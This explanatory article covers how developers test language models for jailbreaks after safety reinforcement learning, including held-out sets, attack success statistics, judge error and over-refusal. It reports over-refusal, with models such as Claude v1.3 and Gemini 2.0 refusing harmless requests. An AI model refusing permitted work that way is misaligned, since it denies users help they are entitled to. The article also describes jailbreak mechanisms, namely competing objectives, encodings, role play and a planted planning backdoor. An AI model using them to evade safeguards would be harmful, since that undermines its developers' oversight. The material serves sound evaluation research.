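# Held-out prompts and adversarial final tests for finding jailbreaks after reinforcement learning

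## Safety reinforcement learning and the three sets of prompts

Safety reinforcement learning is a stage of training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers for safety and helpfulness, and the training software adjusts the model towards higher scores. Developers use this stage to teach models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, while still answering ordinary questions.

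A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release. Developers have trained newer models against the known ones, which has helped but not ended the problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's tests and limits, lists jailbreak vulnerability among the main risks and calls it "still an open research problem".

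Training against known attacks also makes test results hard to interpret. If a model resists all of the thousand attacks it trained on, it may have learned something close to a general rule that it should not help with certain harms however the request is made, or it may only have learned to recognise those attacks. Its score on them would be the same in either case. Developers therefore keep some prompts out of training, keep others hidden from themselves until the model is finished, and compare the results. How much the comparison can prove depends on who saw the prompts and when, and on how much the prompts differ from those in training.

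### One round of training

A training round starts with a batch of prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Many projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes this method as sampling a group of answers to each prompt from the current model and keeping each update close to a fixed reference copy of the model. Without that restraint, training to raise the safety score can make the model lose abilities it had before.

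The grader gives each answer a number, and the update depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score of this answer} - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{spread of scores in the group}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with three refusals, which score 1 each, and one harmful answer, which scores 0. The average score is 0.75, so training pushes against the harmful answer three times as strongly as it pushes towards each refusal.

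If all four answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a defending model on the output of an attacking one, ran into this problem. The model refused most harmful requests in their plain form and complied with most of the disguised ones, so few groups held both kinds of answer. *CHASE* therefore collected the occasional refusals of disguised requests and trained the model on them directly, as examples to copy. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows now and then, so training on an attack that the model never resists may hardly change it.

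The grader is usually another model. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes two graders in combination: a reward model that developers fit to people's preferences between answers, and a "critic", a model with written instructions that marks answers against a rubric. Other projects change the grading with the type of prompt. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), the reward is

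$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_n & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

where $r_s$ is a safety score based on an automated moderation service, $r_n$ is a score for actually doing the task, and $r_f$ is a yes-or-no check on the format of the model's reasoning. Splitting the reward this way gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than one general preference score for all prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) makes the same split, with GPT-4o as the grader, and gives the reason plainly: to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

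Models can also learn the quirks of a particular grader, so keeping test prompts separate from training prompts does little good if the same biased grader marks both. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) guards against this by using Qwen 3 32B to test models trained on GPT-5 mini's verdicts, and vice versa. Its models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, a method closely related to reinforcement learning, and the same precaution applies to both.

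### Counting successful attacks

To compute an attack success rate, researchers take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack to each one, collect the model's answers, and have a judge decide whether each answer gives the harmful help. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the simplest version is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

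Here $P_i$ is a harmful request, $\tau$ is the attack that rewrites it, $L$ is the model, and $J$ is the judge, a person or a program that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

The measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. One published comparison used 392 tries, which would turn a single-try rate of 1% into a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to an older Llama model without any attack, sampled fifty answers to each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had found a single-try rate of 31% on the same requests. A best-of-fifty rate and a single-try rate are different quantities, so a drop from one to the other is not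 evidence that training worked.

The judge makes mistakes too. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that researchers should expect to measure is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. The paper's concern is with comparing different systems. The same trap lies in comparing one model before and after safety training, since training changes how the model writes and may change how often the judge misreads it.

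Researchers also run the requests without any disguise as a baseline. If the model answers many of them, that can mean the requests are poor tests. Some of the "harmful" prompts in the set of 160 asked for things such as tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy.

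### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for why a model that refuses a plain request would grant the same request in disguise. Later work still starts from these two causes.

Jailbreaks can exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker might add innocent-looking instructions about how to word the reply, chosen so that a refusal would break them. One such attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 25% of requests. Inverting the instructions reduced the figure to zero, which suggests that the conflict between objectives caused the harmful answers.

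The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. A model may learn a text encoding or a rare language in pretraining without ever being shown refusals written in it. It can then understand and carry out harmful requests in that form that it would refuse in plain English. The effect can get worse as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, and 91% of its replies to one such attack were classed as "unclear". The more capable GPT-4 understood the same attack and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests.

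Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 requests drawn or adapted from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the companies deliberately tried to break their own models. For every request, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. The companies had known about these requests and had used such examples to inform safety training, but they had not covered these ways of asking.

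Those models and their exact rates are long out of date, but the pattern has appeared again since. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Single techniques succeeded 14.3% of the time and a combination of them 71.4%. These rates come from one fairly small model and may not apply to others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two causes by looking at which domains of language a model's training covered.

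Mismatched generalisation is the harder of the two causes to test for. It should produce failures where safety training had few examples. An in-distribution test, whose prompts share the source and style of the training prompts, will also have few prompts there, so it will tend to miss those failures. To find them, testers need out-of-distribution prompts, which come from a different source or style.

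### Who may look, and when

Developers use three sets of prompts for different purposes. They update the model using its graded answers to the training prompts, which they can read and use from the first day. They never train on the held-out prompts, but run them repeatedly during development to compare versions of the model. The final suite is a set of prompts and attacks for judging the finished model. Nobody runs it on the model until development ends, and ideally the people who built the model have never read it.

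Held-out prompts can therefore influence the final model even though it is never trained on them. If a team builds twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out set, those prompts have affected which version the team kept. This is one form of leakage, meaning any route by which test prompts influence training.

Published work uses "held-out" for both kinds of set, so it helps to check how a developer used the scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project that published its training recipe and models, used one suite of tests for development and another whose scores the team did not examine until the end. The second suite covered every skill the project targeted except safety. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of automated safety judges, was stricter. It built 42,899 test examples from two public benchmarks, kept every item of those benchmarks out of the training pool,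 and used the set only after making all decisions about which judge to select. This makes the set a true final suite, although it tested judges rather than chatbots.

Large companies assign training and final testing to different teams. Google DeepMind's developers run automated safety tests throughout training. A different group runs what *Gemini 2.5* calls assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release. That group gives the developers general findings but withholds the prompts. Google's guidance for outside developers recommends the same arrangement and adds that test data should also be kept out of the training of any classifier used as a filter around the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the specialists who attack the model by hand also work outside the development team and report only high-level findings. Even a general finding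 reveals a little about the test. Developers who learn that the model is weak in long conversations will train it on long conversations, which helps users but makes the next run of the same suite somewhat less independent of training.

Building a test after training can partly substitute for keeping it secret, because nobody can train on a test that does not exist yet. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, partly to clarify which tests of alignment generalisation it had built after training.

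The strictest arrangement so far keeps the developer from seeing the prompts at all. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a cryptographically sealed computing environment. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Before this, one party had to trust the other with its prompts or weights. Sealing the prompts does not make them different from what the developer already trained on, so the test will still be easy if the evaluators write attacks of a familiar type.

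### Diverse and extreme inputs

A final suite is diverse if it covers many attack families, which are groups of jailbreaks that share an approach, such as role play or encoding. Google also asks for variety within families in length, phrasing, tone, topic and complexity, and in whether requests state or hide their purpose. Inputs are extreme if they are at the far end of some scale, for example a very long conversation, a language with little written material, a strange output format, or a request where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

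The 2023 results show the value of testing many kinds of attack. No single attack in that study worked on more than 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and most worked on far fewer, but at least one of 28 attacks worked on every request. Claude v1.3 had different weaknesses. Four attacks that each worked on about half or more of the requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude, while one that splits up sensitive words worked more often on Claude than on GPT-4. A suite with only one or two families of attacks could have ranked either model as more resistant, depending on which families it included.

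Extreme inputs also test abilities that the model gained in pretraining but probably didn't practice in safety training. A model may give no harmful answer because it didn't understand the question, as mostly happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo received encoded requests, but its successor may understand. Wei and colleagues therefore recorded "unclear" responses separately from refusals. Merging the two makes a weak model look safer than it is. The success rate on a suite of extreme inputs doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because the testers chose the inputs for being unusual.

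### Five levels of separation

The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are too coarse for interpreting a test result. A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. Someone could test it on the training forks under new lighting, on a new fork of similar design, on a fork with two or six tines when all the training forks had three to five, or on a wooden two-tined fork seen from below through a glass table. All but the first of these tests fall outside the training data, and the network is less likely to recognise the fork in each successive test.

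Jailbreak tests have a similar scale, and the table shows its five levels. A "pass" means that attack success is both low and lower than it was before training.

| What is new in the test | A pass rules out | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same prompts as in training | Training that had no effect | Memory of individual prompts |
| The request, inside a known attack | Memory of individual requests | Recognition of the attack's fixed wording |
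| The variant of a known attack | Dependence on exact wording | Recognition of the family's general look |
| The attack family | Dependence on the look of the trained families | A rule that holds only in the kind of setting used in training |
| The setting, such as agent tasks in place of chat | Dependence on the chat format | Failure in settings nobody has tried |

There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the 2023 study failed against it, including popular ones from a public website that worked on GPT-4. Its refusals therefore held up against attacks written by outsiders, at least for new requests and probably for new variants. Attacks from other families succeeded, but a developer who had tested only with role play would have measured an attack success rate of zero.

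Safety training can stop working in a new setting, or even make the model more vulnerable there. *SafeEvolve* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser) on three attack families absent from training. Ordinary GRPO training made the model more vulnerable to one of them, a backdoor planted in the agent's planning. Attack success rose to 91%, and the model refused only 0.5% of the time. A version that also revised the safety guidance around the model during training held attack success to 2.5%. The test prompts differed from the training prompts in both the attack and the task, so the result cannot show which change caused the failure. This is a common drawback of tests at the far end of the scale, which are also the most realistic.

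The levels don't strictly rank attacks by difficulty. A known attack translated into a rare language may be harder to resist than an attack from a new family in plain English. Teams also define families differently, so one may count an attack as a new family while another counts it as a variant of a known one. The request and the attack can also vary separately, as in 2023, when old requests got through using new attacks.

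For these reasons, a model cannot be classed simply as having "memorised" or "generalised". A model that refuses new requests in a familiar template has generalised across requests but may still depend on the template. One that refuses every role-play variant has generalised across wordings but may still comply with encoded requests. It is more useful to ask whether refusals persist under each kind of change to the prompt, and how much they weaken.

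### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap, the usual summary measure, is the attack success rate on held-out prompts minus the rate on training prompts. A gap near zero suggests generalisation and a large positive gap suggests memorisation, but the gap alone can be badly misleading because attack families differ in difficulty even before training.

Take an invented example. A developer trains a model against one attack family and keeps another family unseen.

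| | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained family | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| Unseen family | 40% | 25% | 38% |

The gap after training is 25 − 2 = 23 percentage points. Before training it was 40 − 60 = −20 points, because the unseen family was the weaker attack. Dividing each fall by its starting rate gives a reduction of 58/60, or about 97%, for the attacks used in training and 15/40, or about 38%, for the unseen family. Training gave some protection against the unseen family, but proportionally far less than against the attacks it used.

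If the developer had measured only the finished model, the 23-point gap would not show how much the training had generalised. If the unseen family had started at 25%, training had no effect on it. If it had started at 95%, training removed 74% of the successes, which most people would call substantial generalisation. A gap of zero could also be mistaken for generalisation. In this example, an unseen family that succeeds 2% of the time both before and after training produces a zero gap only because the attack was weak to begin with.

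So a claim of generalisation needs four rates: those for trained and unseen attacks, each measured before and after training, with the same judge and the same number of tries. Companies usually announce fewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. This is a large improvement on those tests, but the two refusal rates are not enough to determine whether it reflects a general rule. That depends on how different the test jailbreaks were from Astra's training prompts.

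### Harmless prompts as a control

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect result on every test described so far, but it is useless. Its attack success rate is zero on trained attacks, on unseen families and in settings nobody imagined, so its generalisation gap is also zero. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and developers now commonly report it alongside the results on harmful requests, as Anthropic does for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

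Milder forms of the problem occur in real models. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 generation but refused a wide range of benign requests. Compared with 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer policy violations on English text but scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness. Google then trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash and scored 13.6% higher on helpfulness. 2.0 Flash looks better than 2.5 Flash on violations alone, but some of its lead probably came from refusing too much.

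A general helpfulness test will catch a model that refuses everything, but it can miss one that has learned to refuse whatever looks like an attack. Catching the second kind requires a matched set of harmless requests with the same template, length, language and format as the harmful ones, so that only the thing asked for differs. Wei and colleagues ran a small version of this check with a single harmless request, and Claude v1.3 refused that too when it came in a role-play wrapper. The model's perfect score against role-play attacks was therefore at least partly due to refusing the wrapper regardless of the request inside it.

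Suppose, continuing the invented example, that after training, attacks from the unseen family succeed 3% of the time against each of two models. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, each model refuses 97% of the harmful prompts. Model A refuses 5% of the matched harmless prompts and model B refuses 80%. Subtracting the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one leaves 92 points for A and 17 for B, so only A distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones to any great extent. A model that refused everything would score 100 − 100 = 0. Refusals of the harmless prompts need to be measured before training too, since a model may have been over-cautious from the start. The harmless prompts also help with the encoding problem. If a model answers a harmless request in a strange format, it can read the format, so its failure to answer the harmful version is more likely to be a real refusal.

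Adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts can reduce the helpfulness lost in safety training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), all 15 saved versions of a Llama model trained only on a safety score lost to the original model in head-to-head comparisons on ordinary instructions. With the helpfulness score added, the trained model won 59.4% and 53.2% of the comparisons in two runs. A Qwen model trained the same way still did worse than its original. In three of the four runs with both scores, the attack success rate was no higher than under safety training alone.

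Cybersecurity is a hard case for any such control because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. In tests with its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. The improvement on malicious requests may come partly from better judgement about harm and partly from a greater tendency to refuse anything about cybersecurity. Distinguishing these two causes requires harmless requests that closely match the malicious ones.

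## What probability theory lets a held-back test prove

A developer with a good jailbreak test can train the model on it or keep it back to judge the finished model. Some alignment researchers argue, mainly from a short calculation, that these uses differ in kind rather than degree, even though both favour models that pass.

### Selecting with a test and training on it

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that has the values its developer intended. For jailbreaks, the equivalent is a model that has learned a general rule against helping with certain harms. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to cheat, because a small change to a misaligned model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would turn a fail into a pass.

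If the developer keeps the test back, tries ideas at random and throws away every model that fails, then out of 1,000 candidates 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Another 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds, with $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test":

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

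Odds of one to one are a probability of 50%. The first fraction, here 9, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass favours alignment. Only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer should expect to pay for five or six training runs to get a candidate that passes.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training. The easiest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty is the small change that turns a fail into a pass. Almost every model then passes, and the share that is aligned may stay near the original 10%. This figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, because it depends on a guess about how training would change the models.

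The result of selection depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 × 1/99, a probability of about 2%, so holding the test back adds little. Several weak tests can provide stronger evidence if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. With the original numbers, a model that passes two independent tests has odds of 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9, a probability of 90%. In the 1% case, a model would have to pass seven independent tests for the probability to exceed 50%.

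Independence between two jailbreak suites is a strong assumption. It requires that misaligned models that pass one suite be no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the other. Two suites built from the same attack families tend to miss the same weaknesses. Suppose a model that has passed the first suite has a 50% chance of being aligned. If 90% of the aligned models that pass the first suite also pass the second, and half of the misaligned ones do, passing the second raises that chance to only 64%.

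### Objections to the argument

The calculation treats each training idea as a separate draw, but ideas from one research community or company probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability drops to 10%, because the earlier failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without a test. The outcomes of real ideas are presumably partly correlated, so anyone interpreting a pass needs to know how many models failed before it.

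Another objection is that there is no sharp line between training and validation (checking a model on data kept out of training), because ordinary training already rewards many things that go along with alignment. Training on a test can make the test less informative and still be worth it, if it also makes aligned models more common. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made every model pass. The test would then be useless, but a passing model would be aligned with probability 60%, compared with 50% from selection, and would take one training run instead of five or six. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but probability theory can't settle the dispute over how training changes the two fractions in it.

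Developers also choose each new idea based on the scores of earlier versions, rather than at random, and try to get the score as high as they can. Held-out prompts that a team consults every week are therefore partway between the two uses, while a final suite that the team runs once is much closer to pure selection. Experiments have also found that training against one safety measure can weaken another that nobody trained on.

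Developers can train a model on some families of jailbreak attacks and hold back others for testing.

### What zero failures show

Many final tests end with a count of zero. If the true attack success rate is $p$ and the $n$ attacks are independent draws, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

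By the rule of three, if none of n attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n. With no successes in 300 attacks the bound is 1%, so the model might still give a harmful answer to one attack in a hundred. A model with that rate would resist all 300 attacks about one time in twenty. A single success raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 attacks.

The usual error bar, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails here. It is zero when the measured rate $\hat p$ is zero, as if the test had proved the model perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two alternatives for small tests, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the bound above, is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary. The usual method also has problems when $\hat p$ isn't zero. In the paper's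 simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the rule of three to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. For jailbreaks, the detection method is the judge. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, then no flagged answers in 300 attacks raises the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 1%/0.8, or 1.25%.

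The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how rare the failure is. For several suite sizes, the table gives the upper bound on the failure rate and the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes with no failures. The chances come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
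|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result, meaning no failures, on that many prompts is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate but nearly useless for ruling out a rate of 0.01%. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. With 520 prompts, it moves the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Clean results are therefore strong evidence against common failures, and critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether go too far.

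Showing that training improved a model takes many more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With AdvBench, the chance is only 22.6%. The four-rate comparison between trained and unseen attacks needs at least this much data when the rates are low, and few published test suites are large enough.

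All of these bounds apply only to attacks from the same source as the suite, however many prompts it contains.

### Repeated attempts

The earlier formula for repeated tries shows how little a low failure rate can mean against a persistent attacker. At a 0.1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%$$

A suite of 300 attacks with no successes can't rule out a success rate of 1%, at which 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce a success. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 tries below 5%, the rate per try must be below about 0.005%. Under the rule of three, showing this would take about 58,000 attacks without a success. As a rough guide, the test needs almost sixty times as many attacks as the number of attempts it is meant to cover.

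Developers are a long way from that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Only some of those queries are attacks, but the gap is still enormous.

The 63% figure assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which fits an attacker who draws a new prompt each time better than one who resends the same prompt. If one prompt in a thousand always works on a model and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.1%, and resending a randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If every prompt works 0.1% of the time on another model, the average rate is the same, but resending any prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A suite that samples one answer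 per prompt can't distinguish these two models.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three samples for 81.7% of its pairs of prompts and models, with most failures coming from a small group of prompts. Three samples are too few to show that the other prompts are safe, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 73% chance of drawing none in three tries. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from one sample differed from the majority verdict of twenty samples on about 7.5% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Majority verdicts are a lenient standard for jailbreaks, since a prompt that works in six tries out of twenty counts as safe.

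Repeated sampling can also help predict failures too rare for the test to contain. Jones and colleagues measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output for each prompt, including very small probabilities that a yes-or-no test would record as a pass. They converted these to scores, $-\log(-\log p)$, and used the ten highest to fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high was. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts with that margin of error are useful for planning but imprecise. The method also assumes that attacks in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, and a new attack family would break that assumption.

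### Prompts that fail together

The formulas so far treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Jailbreak suites rarely work like that, because their builders write many variants from a few templates, and a model that resists one variant will probably resist its siblings. The standard correction is the design effect, which gives an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

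$m$ is the number of prompts in each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 1,000 prompts are split into 20 equal families, $m = 50$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 39 independent ones.

Adding a new family to a final suite increases its effective size far more than adding another hundred variants of an old one. With 20 families and the same correlation, the effective size cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40, however many prompts each family contains. Spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 200 families of five raises it to 333.

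The correction is only approximate when there are no failures. Putting 39 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 8%, in place of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would give. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such cases, which gives each family its own failure rate. For this example, the chance of a clean result under that model is

$$\left[\prod_{j=1}^{50}\left(1-\frac{p}{j}\right)\right]^{20}$$

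and setting it to 5% gives a bound of about 3.3%. That is less alarming than 8% but still eleven times the naive figure.

Ordinary benchmarks show the effect too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions made the error bar three times as wide on one reading test but only a tenth wider on another. According to *GYROval* (2026), the usual adjustment for groups gives error bars that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups, and many jailbreak suites have fewer families than that.

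Several answers to one prompt form a group as well. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 held-out prompts got a harmful response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience.

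The same caution applies to human testers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. Running a hundred trials would require a hundred separate starts, with different experts or at least with nothing carried over from one attempt to the next.

### How reuse spoils a test

A short calculation shows how much choosing a model by its held-out score can flatter the winner. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and all 20 have a true attack success rate of 5%. It tests each on 500 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest score. The standard error of each score is

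$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{500}}\approx 0.97\%$$

If the errors are independent, the lowest of 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors below the average. The winning checkpoint therefore scores about 5 − 1.87 × 0.97 = 3.2%, and the team appears to have removed more than a third of the successful attacks when it has removed none. On fresh prompts, the same checkpoint would score about 5%. Running all the checkpoints on the same 500 prompts makes their errors similar, which makes the apparent improvement smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the winning checkpoint scores about 3.7%.

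Repeating a final test until a model passes causes the same problem. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of resisting all 300 attacks in a test. If a developer submits 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

Researchers have measured this winner's curse outside safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts on maths and law questions with eleven open-weight models. The winner's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1 to 3 percentage points above their reference, though part of the difference came from comparing slightly different selection rules. Public leaderboards have the same weakness. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models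 by users' votes. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4.

The winner's curse gets worse when a developer combines many small choices made on the same held-out data. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst working with pure noise, where no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. The analyst had 10,000 variables and kept those whose correlation with the label looked similar in the training data and the held-out data. A predictor built from 500 of these scored over 63% on the held-out data, because each variable matched those labels slightly by chance and the predictor combined the matches. A team does much the same thing when it keeps every small change to its training recipe that lowers the held-out attack rate.

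The simplest fix is a final suite that isn't used to choose the checkpoint. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the winner would score 5% on this suite on average, which is its true rate. But every new round of choices needs fresh prompts, and good attacks take a lot of work to write.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offered a way to use one held-out set many times. Developers never see the set. They send questions to a program called Thresholdout, where a question might be "what is this model's attack success rate?" The program handles each one as follows:

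1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus a little random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two were close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

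The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing facts about a group while revealing almost nothing about any member. If the answers reveal that little about each held-out prompt, nobody can use them to fit a model to the prompts' quirks. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout's answers stayed within about 4 points of the truth.

The guarantee requires that the held-out examples be independent draws from one distribution, that developers can access them only through the program, and that each question ask for an average of scores between 0 and 1. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only with about the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* gives the limit simply as quadratically many questions, compared with linearly many for naive reuse.

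Jailbreak testing fits these conditions poorly. Attacks come in families, so they aren't independent draws, and next year's attacks come from a different distribution. Developers also want to read the conversations in which their model failed, to find out what to fix. After safety training, attack success is usually much lower on the training prompts than on held-out ones, so almost every question would use up a unit of the budget. Developers could save some of the budget because the theorem allows them to replace the training average with any other estimate, such as the rate on a separate development set.

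The numbers are also discouraging. The proof guarantees that all $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the truth, with probability $1-\beta$ and budget $B$, if the held-out set has at least

$$n=\frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

examples. For 20 questions, an error of 2 percentage points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, that is about 28 million prompts. The constants are evidently loose, since the experiment worked with 10,000 examples, but a suite of 500 attacks is nowhere near the range that the theorem covers.

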